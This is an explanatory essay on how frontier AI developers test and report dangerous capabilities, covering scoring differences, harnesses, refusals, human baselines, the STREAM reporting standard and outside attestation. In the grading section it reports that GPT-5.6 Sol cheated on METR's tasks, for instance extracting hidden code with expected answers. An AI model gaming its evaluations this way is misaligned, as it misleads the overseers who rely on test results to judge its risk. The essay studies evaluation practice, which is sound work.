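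### Capability tests can't carry the weight placed on them

Sceptics make two separate complaints, one about what the tests can show and the other about what happens afterwards.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities. They can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failure doesn't show that it is unable to, because better prompting, better tools or more attempts might have produced a success. Many arguments for a model's safety need an upper bound, because they assume that a model which doesn't show an ability in testing probably can't use it to cause harm, and that evaluators will see warning signs before dangerous abilities arrive.

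This objection is to rule-out tests, and if it is right, neither a reporting standard nor a government laboratory would fix the problem. According to the paper, current methods cannot overcome these limits, though evaluators who put in enough effort can assess certain risks of misuse. The paper is more pessimistic about assessing the risk of AI systems causing harm autonomously and about forecasting the abilities of future models. The objection matters less once a developer has stopped claiming that a model is below a threshold, as Anthropic has with CB-1. It then matters most at the next threshold up, such as help with novel weapons, where the developer still relies on not having seen the ability.

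Other critics question the reasoning that connects scores to conclusions. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* finds that developers often publish results that look strong and then conclude that the model isn't too dangerous, usually without explaining why. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* compares evaluations with forecasts of AI risk, which its author considers basically guesses. A test with many adjustable details gives its designer many chances to get the expected answer, and the resulting number looks more objective than it is. The thread recommends keeping tests as simple as possible. That is hard to do with a realistic test, such as a long agent task in a simulated laboratory, because it requires many more design choices than a quiz.

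The complaint about consequences would apply even if the tests were excellent. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators' work makes sense only if companies are banned from deploying dangerous systems, and only if those systems do no serious harm before deployment. The American state laws set no score at which a developer must withhold a model. A published evaluation can then look like a safety check that the model passed, even though no result would have required the company to stop. On this view, a testing mandate helps companies justify continued development.

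Anton Leicht is friendlier to evaluations in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, where he says they provide vital insights. But he worries that the incentives favour less helpful tests, that people misread the results, and that evaluations contribute to a "normalization of inaction", in which people get used to alarming results because nobody responds to them. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says good tests are better than nothing, but also doubts that the results will affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice.

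### How people combine these positions

Many of these proposals are compatible because they address different questions: who chooses a test, who runs it, what the report must state, and what must happen after a bad result. Hassabis wants developers to submit their models to his standards body and publish model reports. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and transparency reports. Amodei wants both a federal agency and evaluators with employee-like access inside each company. Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. Even the sceptical paper on upper bounds builds on its authors' earlier proposal that safety arguments should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, which amounts to a reporting requirement.

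Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but "can't change companies' behavior" without other measures. The measures she listed include something from almost every camp: measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities.

Some conflicts remain. A common protocol would fix in place the methods that Karnofsky wants companies to keep revising. Anyone who thinks the tests can't detect the danger will see little point in spending public money to run them more consistently.

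### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to seven questions that evidence can help to answer.

- Can people compare results from different developers? If they mostly can, analysts could start pooling them now, and the case for a single tester would be weaker.
- Do published reports disclose enough for outsiders to check them? "Trust but verify" depends on this more than any rival proposal.
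- Does standardising tests do more good than harm? A common protocol makes scores comparable, but it can preserve a poor test or give developers a fixed target to train towards. Hassabis's frequent updates and hidden tests are meant to prevent this.
- Does pooling add knowledge? Many small studies can together reveal something that each was too small to detect. But if they share a flaw, an average of their results has the same flaw.
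- Do results track real danger? If they don't, better reporting will produce clear accounts of uninformative tests.
- Do results change decisions? A valid warning achieves little if the developer has already decided to release the model and nobody else can intervene.
- How have similar arrangements worked in other fields? McCaslin and colleagues take encouragement from reporting standards in clinical trials and a warning from Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests. Karnofsky considers nuclear power and medicine poor models for a field this young. Hassabis takes his model from finance, which Bogen cites, along with aviation, as a field where third-party assessments have repeatedly shown their limits.

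## Whether results from separate developers can be compared

Developers with equally capable models can report very different scores because they test them differently. Suppose three developers each have a model that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts at each task in a test. Developer A allows one attempt per task and reports 20%. Developer B allows ten and counts a task as solved if any of them works. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so B reports about 89%. Developer C also allows one attempt, but tests a version of its model that refuses half the time, and reports 10%. If each developer has promised stronger protections at a score of 50%, only B has to provide them.

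An analyst who knows how many attempts each company allowed still can't convert A's score into B's. The jump from 20% to 89% assumes the model has the same 20% chance on every task. If it always solved one task in five and never solved the others, ten attempts would still give 20%. Most real tests probably lie in between, so A's 20% could correspond to anything from 20% to 89% on B's method. Refusals create a similar problem. If C allowed ten attempts, it would report about 65% for a model that refused at random half the time, which is above the threshold, but only 45% for one that always refused the same half of the tasks, which is below it.

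Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, but got about 0.72 when it recalculated the result with several attempts, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

The right number of attempts to allow a model depends partly on whether an attacker could tell which one had worked. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has succeeded, so ten tries take little time. Someone following a laboratory protocol may not discover a mistake for weeks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that letting models resubmit answers to a set of very hard expert questions raised their scores by 25 points when testers told them whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when testers didn't.

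Besides the number of attempts, eight choices can make two developers' results differ: the model version, the safeguards, the elicitation effort, the harness, changes to the questions, the grading, the human baseline and the assumed attacker.

### The model and its safeguards

Two reports may use the same name for different versions of a model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints (snapshots from different points in development) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the later checkpoint was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The earlier checkpoint had not completed both, so labelling both sets of results "Mythos Preview" would hide that difference.

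Safeguards can reverse the ranking of two developers' models, depending on how refusals are scored. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's biology filters switched off. It scored 64.7% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work with especially worrying viruses, and refused almost nothing. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions. It ranks above GPT-5.5 if refusals are excluded, but it can't score above 10% if they count as wrong answers. Excluding refusals is the better way to measure knowledge, but it bases Opus 4's score on less than a tenth of the questions, and those are unlikely to be a random sample.

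A refusal doesn't always mean the model withheld the answer. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a protein-design task but then completed part of it.

Refusal rates also vary a lot among one company's models. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that three Claude models each refused a task about designing DNA fragments more than half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.0 never refused. OpenAI reports in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that its released models always refused on one test. Their score of about 0%, compared with roughly 20% for human experts, therefore measures only their safeguards.

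### Elicitation and the harness

Developers differ in how hard they work to bring out a model's abilities (elicitation). On one set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, but had scored 0.51 when tested by the nonprofit evaluator METR. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Both cases come from *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which cites them as examples of poor elicitation, so they may not be typical.

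Part of this effort is computing budget, which testers count in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen and colleagues gave ten models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on 71 capture-the-flag puzzles. All ten were still improving at the limit, so a smaller budget would have understated what each could do. But the effect of a larger budget varies by task, so analysts have no standard correction to apply. On a set of difficult medical questions, budgets hundreds of times larger than usual added only 0.3 points. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds a similar contrast within cybersecurity, where larger budgets raised success on attack puzzles, though unevenly across models, but made no meaningful difference on a defensive test.

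The harness can matter even more than the budget. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores at the maximum reasoning setting as 62.7% with a standard harness and 98.6% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory. The model's best score with the second harness was 99.9%, at a different reasoning setting.

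OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained how this could happen, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest history once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

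OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its products. ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses, a standard one to compare models using the same minimal software and another to measure how well a model does with its own developer's tools. For dangerous capabilities, results with the developer's tools are probably more useful, because an attacker can use those tools too. But if every developer tests with its own tools, a difference between two scores reflects the software as well as the models.

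Readers can easily miss that two scores came from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score. Many outlets compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and acknowledged that it had published the comparison too. Astra still beat Sol by 55 points on the standard harness, so the comparison exaggerated a real difference.

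ARC-AGI-3 tests general ability and does not directly measure capabilities related to weapons or cyberattacks. But it shows how a harness can change a score, as do other general tests of AI agents. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on one coding benchmark. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found gaps of up to 28 points for a single model on a test of everyday assistant tasks. He had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but the results contradicted this, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

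### The questions and the grading

Developers often change a public test before they use it. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, some with images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the text questions and warns against treating the score as a result on the whole test. OpenAI made ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory protocols, open-ended, but the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses the multiple-choice version.

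The effect of removing answer options from a test is hard to predict. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model scored 90% on a test of social bias with answer options and 99% on the same questions without them. It also cites earlier work in which removing the options lowered scores on ability tests by about 25 points.

Results from different developers can be roughly compared when they use the same virology test. SecureBio gave the unreleased GPT-5.5 a score of 52% on the full Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic's score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 appears to come from the same test. Both are far above the expert average of about 22%, and no plausible change of method would close that gap. The six-point difference between the models is much weaker evidence of a real difference in capability, because Anthropic's software update alone moved Opus 5's score by four points, and the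 two testers may have differed in other ways.

Grading can change a result even after the model has finished the test. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its usual harness. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR therefore calculated three figures:

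| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both, so Sol's ranking depends on how cheating is graded. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is sensible for measuring honest software work. But a model that breaks into its test environment has shown some hacking skill, and someone assessing cyber risk might not want to record that as a failure.

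METR's test, like ARC-AGI-3, measures general ability. The closest equivalent in cybersecurity is an audit, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026). Berriche, Shalby and colleagues ran ten models on eight benchmarks, then changed the surrounding procedure while keeping the questions the same. One benchmark ignores any answer its software can't read. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, so it scored 100%. If the unreadable answers count as wrong, it scored 0.2%. With a standard procedure that could read its answers, it scored 70.9%. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark when the procedure changed.

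Most of these benchmarks test security knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. The largest effects came from faults that affected particular models. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 0.3% on one benchmark because every request had failed, which a careful developer would surely notice. Typical effects were smaller, with a median change of 1.3 points among the models affected by the choice of software for reading answers. GPT-5.4's rank never changed by more than one place.

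But some of the disagreement comes from choices that reasonable people make differently. Two of the benchmarks ask the model which hacking group was behind an attack. One can give credit for naming a related group, while the other gives credit only for the correct one. Their rankings of the same ten models barely agree, with a correlation of 0.24, where 1 means an identical order.

### The human baseline and the assumed attacker

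Developers often compare a model's score with that of human experts, but the expert baseline can be set in several ways. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* uses three. For OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, the baseline is 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the virology test, it is the average expert's score of 22%. For a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, it is 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Answers chosen this way usually score higher than a typical expert's, so a model could outscore most of the experts and still fall below that baseline.

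The groups are also small. The averages in *ABC-Bench* come from 9 to 13 people per task, and SecureBio notes that one expert in its comparison answered only two questions.

Developers also assume different attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project by James Zhang at Tsinghua University, collects the attacker descriptions from twelve developers' safety frameworks. For chemical and biological weapons, Amazon's framework refers to someone who is not a subject expert, Anthropic's to people with an undergraduate science degree, and one of Microsoft's thresholds to an expert with a PhD. The frameworks from Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe any attacker.

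The paper argues that these differences make results incomparable in a way that readers may not see. Two companies can appear to measure the same risk while each "is measuring a delta against a different zero". Suppose a model raises novices' success rate at planning an experiment from 5% to 20%, and trained biologists' from 40% to 60%. A study of novices can report that the success rate quadrupled. A study of biologists can report that it rose by only half, even though the biologists gained more percentage points and ended up far more capable. Both figures are correct, but if two companies each reported one of them for their own model, an analyst comparing them would learn very little about which model was more dangerous.

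Published trials give participants different amounts of time. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices had an hour and a half for a set of virology questions and five hours for biology coding tasks, while participants in Anthropic's bioweapon-planning trial had up to two days. In the first trial, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search, but there is no obvious way to convert a result from one trial into a result from the other.

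The project proposes that evaluators describe the attacker before the test begins, using six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. For example, a lone microbiology researcher with access to a university laboratory already knows the basics, so a knowledge quiz would reveal little about how much a model could help, and a long planning task would be more useful. The description also affects the number of attempts, since an attacker with a week and little money may not be able to make a hundred.

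The argument is strongest for human uplift studies, where the result is a difference from a baseline that depends on the attacker. A model's score on a quiz doesn't depend on who the attacker is, although the choice of pass mark does. Describing the attacker would let readers tell which studies they can compare, but it wouldn't by itself make the numbers comparable. The paper doesn't recommend that developers agree on one attacker, and two clearly described attackers still give two different baselines.

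### Whether regulators need to compare developers

One reply is that regulators have little need to compare developers' results. Under the American state laws, an official only has to check whether a company's model crossed the company's own threshold and what the company did next. Each developer could score its models in any unit, as long as it used the same one every time.

METR's work on Sol gives this reply some support. METR had no reliable time horizon for Sol, but it still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A very rough measurement is enough if a threshold is far above what a model can do. However, METR based its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI, which suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Comparing Sol with the state of the art partly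 means comparing it with other companies' models, so even this conclusion needed some comparison between developers.

How strict a threshold is also depends on how the company tests. In the example at the start of this section, B's promise to act at 50% is much stricter than A's, because B counts the best of ten attempts. Both companies can keep their promises while A protects the public far less. An official who looks at each company alone would find no violation and might not notice the difference.

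One developer's results over time are easier to interpret, but only if its method stays the same. Suppose that B's next model succeeds on 40% of attempts, up from 20%, but B now allows one attempt instead of ten. Its reported score would fall from 89% to 40% even though the model had become more capable. Something like this could happen in practice, since *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts on AI research tasks and later allowed one. SecureBio could not say whether GPT-5.5 would refuse dangerous requests less often than GPT-5.4 after release, because the older model was tested with filters that were off for the newer one.

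Keeping every setting fixed can still produce a misleading trend. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models make better use of large budgets, so a small fixed budget hides more and more of the improvement. They recommend testing each generation of models over the same wide range of budgets. A developer that wants a trustworthy trend will therefore sometimes have to retest its old models.

Several uses of the results survive without comparability between developers, and others don't:

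| Use of the results | Does it work if developers' methods differ? |
|---|---|
| Checking that a developer ran the tests it promised | Yes |
| Choosing safeguards for one model | Yes, if the threshold suits the method |
| Following one developer's models over time | Yes, if old and new models get the same test |
| Showing that some model can do a dangerous task | Yes |
| Finding the most dangerous model | Only if the gap is much larger than the effect of the methods |
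| Averaging scores across the industry | No |
| Setting one pass mark for every developer | No |

The fourth row works because a single real success shows that at least one model can do the dangerous task, whatever harness the developer used. Governments could act on that without knowing how the other models compare. Five reports of failure would be much less informative, because of the lower-bound problem sceptics raise.

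Whether evaluators can identify the most dangerous model depends heavily on the test they use. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well a ranking of models holds up when the harness changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing published research and 0.15 on one about using websites, with wide uncertainty around both. An official can't tell from a model report whether a score came from a test whose rankings hold up. To find out, someone has to run the same models through the same test in several ways. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a small exercise of this sort, in which the EU's AI Office and its British and Australian counterparts ran two cybersecurity benchmarks on two open models while varying the prompts and removing tools. Companies that report to the Office have no duty to do the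 same.

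## What developers' published reports disclose

An outsider who wants to compare two developers' scores needs to know how each developer ran its test, and the model report is usually the only place to find out. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, gives the most detailed account of what such a report should contain.

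STREAM grew out of a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of its authors, had written to analyse earlier reports on weapons-related tests. The three lead authors each extended the checklist separately, noting what recent reports tended to leave out, and then merged their drafts. After revising the result with outside experts, they had five people grade two recent reports with it, to see whether different readers would reach similar scores. They also changed or dropped criteria that advisers considered too sensitive to publish. The finished standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

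| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and ability that the test concerns, the scores that would count for or against danger, a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the marking guide, how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards switched on, the prompts, tools and computing budget |
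| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, its uncertainty, the number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were, how long they had and how they scored, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The verdict, the evidence that would have changed it, the time staff had to consider the results before release |

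Some criteria are alternatives, so they don't all apply to any one test. A multiple-choice quiz, for instance, needs no graders.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and some further details. A report earns one point for both, half a point for the minimum alone, and nothing otherwise. For example, a report that gives an average score of 47% with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 53% earns half a point for uncertainty, and it earns the other half if it also says that the average comes from ten runs. A report that gives the number of runs but no interval earns nothing. The information has to be in the report itself, so a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count.

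McCaslin and colleagues consider a report open to independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. This strict rule gives all omissions equal weight. A missing forecast of the model's future performance disqualifies a report just as a missing model version does, although a missing version makes comparison far harder.

STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer could run a useless test, describe it perfectly and get full marks, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. The grades can also miss omissions. A few criteria apply only when there is something to disclose, such as a known flaw in the test, and readers can't tell when a developer has failed to disclose it. A test that the developer ran but didn't report gets no grade.

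### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, published in October 2025, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Righetti, who had all helped to write STREAM, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of their time. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have written them to fit it. For most tests, two of the researchers graded separately and the group then settled disagreements, although only one person did the first grading of the Gemini report. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment.

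The study gives these counts for individual tests:

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Biology tasks from the LAB-Bench set (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test and a public weapons-knowledge test (its joint best results) | 5 of 19 |

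Even the best-reported tests met only about half of the criteria that applied to them. The companies did not all leave out the same things. Of the 23 criteria in the study's overall count, 16 were each met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. A developer that copied the best practice from each of its rivals would therefore improve its reporting a lot, but would still fall well short of STREAM's standard.

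All three companies used some version of the virology test, but their reporting was uneven. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human experts' score, which OpenAI and Anthropic included. Readers of its report could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat earlier Gemini models on six tests, but not whether any of the scores was worrying. When Reed and his co-authors added expert scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is skewed in Gemini's favor on the virology test because the experts had taken a harder version.

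OpenAI's report shows how a small difference in test format can hide progress. The company used a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which asks for every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so this was hardly concealment. But someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology.

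No report met the remaining seven criteria. The study singles out three of them:

- None of the reports included a sample question. The Claude 4 report describes a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and without an example readers can't tell whether the questions ask for facts that anyone could look up or for a workable plan.
- None gave full details of elicitation, so readers can't judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak effort to test it.
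- None stated what results would have led the company to a different verdict. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but didn't explain how the benchmarks would combine.

### From the scores to the verdict

The last of these omissions matters most to anyone who has to act on a report. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, criticized the same three reports for it in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, although he was judging the companies' reasoning rather than using a checklist.

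OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests. OpenAI considered o3's performance on one of them close to saturation, and o3 matched or beat the experts on the other three. These results fit a model that can already give novices meaningful help at least as well as they fit one that is about to. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its conclusion, but it didn't give them.

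Anthropic's cybersecurity section has a similar problem. The company stated that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but gave no figure. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten two of the three. Anthropic still ruled out dangerous ability, and Stein-Perlman could not follow its reasoning. He also noticed that Anthropic had declared one set of biology tasks saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger when it reported on Sonnet 3.7, but stated in the Claude 4 report that the models fell below the threshold on those tasks, without mentioning its earlier view.

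He is less critical of Google DeepMind's cybersecurity results, which he thinks were low enough to suggest that the model was safe. His only objection is that the company never said what score would have changed its conclusion.

Reed and his co-authors accept that a developer may weigh many kinds of evidence together and be unable to reduce the judgement to a rule. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, which the company could revise later. OpenAI already has "indicative thresholds" for internal use. Publishing such a list would take little effort and would help outsiders check a verdict more than any other missing detail would.

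### Whether reporting has improved

There seems to be no published STREAM grading of a later report, so the evidence on newer reports is patchy. Reed and his co-authors had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the industry's average score on Stanford's 2025 transparency index fell from the year before. Both could be true, because the index covers much more than safety tests.

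Some newer examples look better. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic ran the final rounds of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. The company's September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1 includes much of what STREAM recommends, such as warning scores and an expert baseline, although its two verdicts on CB-1 don't quite match.

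Recent reports from the other two companies still have some of the old gaps. For example, OpenAI does not state what score on its simulated laboratory test would be worrying, and the scores for Gemini 4 Argon are unexplained. These scattered observations can't show which company now reports best.

### Results with and without safeguards

Two of STREAM's elicitation criteria cover the model version and the safeguards active during testing. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) goes further and argues that developers should test each model with and without safeguards. Testing without them estimates what an attacker could do after stealing the model or getting around its protections, while testing with them shows how often the released product helps someone who simply asks.

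Results on a model's dangerous knowledge and on its refusals have to be interpreted together. If a model lacks dangerous knowledge and refuses dangerous requests, it poses little risk even if the developer publishes its weights. If it lacks the knowledge but answers anyway, it may be safe today, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model. A model that has the knowledge but refuses reliably may be safe on the developer's own servers, where the main worries are theft and ways to bypass the safeguards. A model that has the knowledge and complies isn't ready for release in any form.

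Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. They estimated knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused, and compliance from 39 versions that were more openly dangerous. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but o1 complied with 10–15% of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with half. A report that gave only the knowledge scores would have made the two look equally risky. The figures are too old and the compliance test too small to provide much evidence about the developers, and Bowen and colleagues don't offer them as safety verdicts.

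One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if the model can't do anything dangerous, its refusal rate doesn't matter. This is reasonable for a decision about one release, but it leaves a government without early evidence of how well the developer's safeguards will work on a stronger model. The other objection is that a version without safeguards is itself dangerous to keep. Bowen and colleagues would restrict access to it, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

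The version without safeguards isn't a perfect measure of ability either. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, the version with safeguards scored higher, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also does some damage to the model's ability. That is another reason to publish scores for both versions.

### Who ran the test, and on what terms

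STREAM contains little about the evaluators. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies, and scored each from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of information. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what was being evaluated (1.25). The lowest were for the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were chosen, who paid them and whether they had conflicts of interest.

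Only three of the 20 reports included anything on integrity, and those tended to describe the contracts of people who took the test for comparison rather than of those who ran it. None stated when its findings would no longer hold, for instance after further training of the model. Quality also varied within companies. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, so it is hard to predict from a developer's name how much its next report will contain.

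The scale is coarse, and the sample includes general technical papers that aren't mainly about dangerous capabilities. But the low scores for access and integrity are hard to dismiss, because they hold for government institutes and nonprofit evaluators as well as for companies. Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, who said that policymakers have little time for these reports and read them only for the main points. If so, extra detail will mostly help officials indirectly, through specialists who read the reports closely.

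### Developers that publish much less

The three companies in the STREAM study were among the most open, so their reports are weak evidence about the rest of the industry. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute counted 36 pages on severe risks in the Claude 4 report, 16 in the o3 report, 8 in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report and 1 in Meta's Llama 4 report. Meta described chemical and biological tests but gave no numbers. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had published nothing on such tests for the models in the comparison.

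The Indian Express reported a later, much larger count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model, and only nine had one by launch day.

The figure is easy to misuse because it covers every release since 2021, including many that were surely too weak to pose a catastrophic risk. The companies may also have run tests and kept the results private. SemiAnalysis gave no matching figure for American companies, which publish safety reports only for some of their major releases, so the 3.6% doesn't measure how much less open Chinese developers are than American ones. On the other hand, the definition was generous, since a test for toxic language or privacy was enough to count.

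According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Anyone estimating catastrophic risk across the industry from model reports will therefore have almost no evidence about these developers' models.

### Secrecy and the outside witness

Developers can answer many of these complaints by saying that the missing details would help attackers, but this justifies only a few of the omissions above. For example, a full account of how a model solved a step in making a pathogen could serve as instructions, and McCaslin and colleagues don't want companies to publish that.

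Concern about misuse can't explain why Google DeepMind left out expert scores that others had already published, or why OpenAI and Anthropic left out confidence intervals on a test for which Google DeepMind gave them. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how many times a developer ran a test, and would learn much more about which model to misuse from the headline scores, which companies publish anyway.

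Of the three details missing from every report, the sample question is the easiest to justify withholding, but OpenAI published redacted examples in 2024. Companies might also worry that later models will learn the answers from published questions, but one example from a whole test does little harm. The case for withholding elicitation methods is mixed. Some could show attackers how to get round safeguards. Others are commercially valuable, which is a different reason for secrecy, though the American state laws also allow companies to redact trade secrets. The list of results that would have changed the verdict is the hardest to justify withholding on security grounds, because a company can state a pass mark without revealing any questions.

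Companies may also use secrecy selectively. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that redactions protect sensitive information but never hide a finding merely because it makes the developer look bad. Readers of a redacted report cannot check whether the company followed this rule, so someone else has to see the full text.

Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive detail out of its public report without losing points if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, for attestation. The report must then state that the body has seen that specific material and include a statement from the body. For example, the body could confirm that the developer followed best practice in elicitation without revealing its prompts. Bowen and colleagues similarly suggest that companies send full methods and results to government institutes, which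 would write public summaries for the model reports.

Developers already allow some outside review and testing. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists reviews of developers' own risk assessments, and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that METR carried out in partnership with Anthropic in September 2026. But an outside body can test a model without vouching for what its developer withheld. In an attestation, the outside body has to identify the withheld material, confirm that it saw this material, and state whether it supports the published claim.

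Attestation also depends on information that Staufer and colleagues found missing. A statement from an outside body is weak evidence if readers don't know who chose the body, who paid it and how much it could see. In the interviews, experts noted that developers give outside evaluators access voluntarily, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. A statement from a government institute with a legal right to the material would be more convincing.

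Even a good attestation shows only whether one company's claim is sound, not the settings analysts would need to compare that company's score with another's. An institute that examined the withheld details from several developers could attempt the comparison itself, but the public would have to trust its result.

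## How far tests can be standardised, and at what cost

Even if two developers described their tests in full, readers often couldn't convert one score into the other. To produce comparable numbers, developers have to do at least some things in the same way. "Standardised testing" can mean standardising any of these:

| What everyone does the same way | What readers gain | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
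| The report | They can see how two tests differ | The tests themselves |
| The running conditions, such as attempts, tools and safeguards | They can rule out procedure as the cause of a gap | The tasks |
| The tasks | They can compare models on the same questions, if the conditions also match | What each company concludes from a score |
| The assumed attacker and the threshold | They can expect the same verdict from the same evidence | How well each company gathers that evidence |
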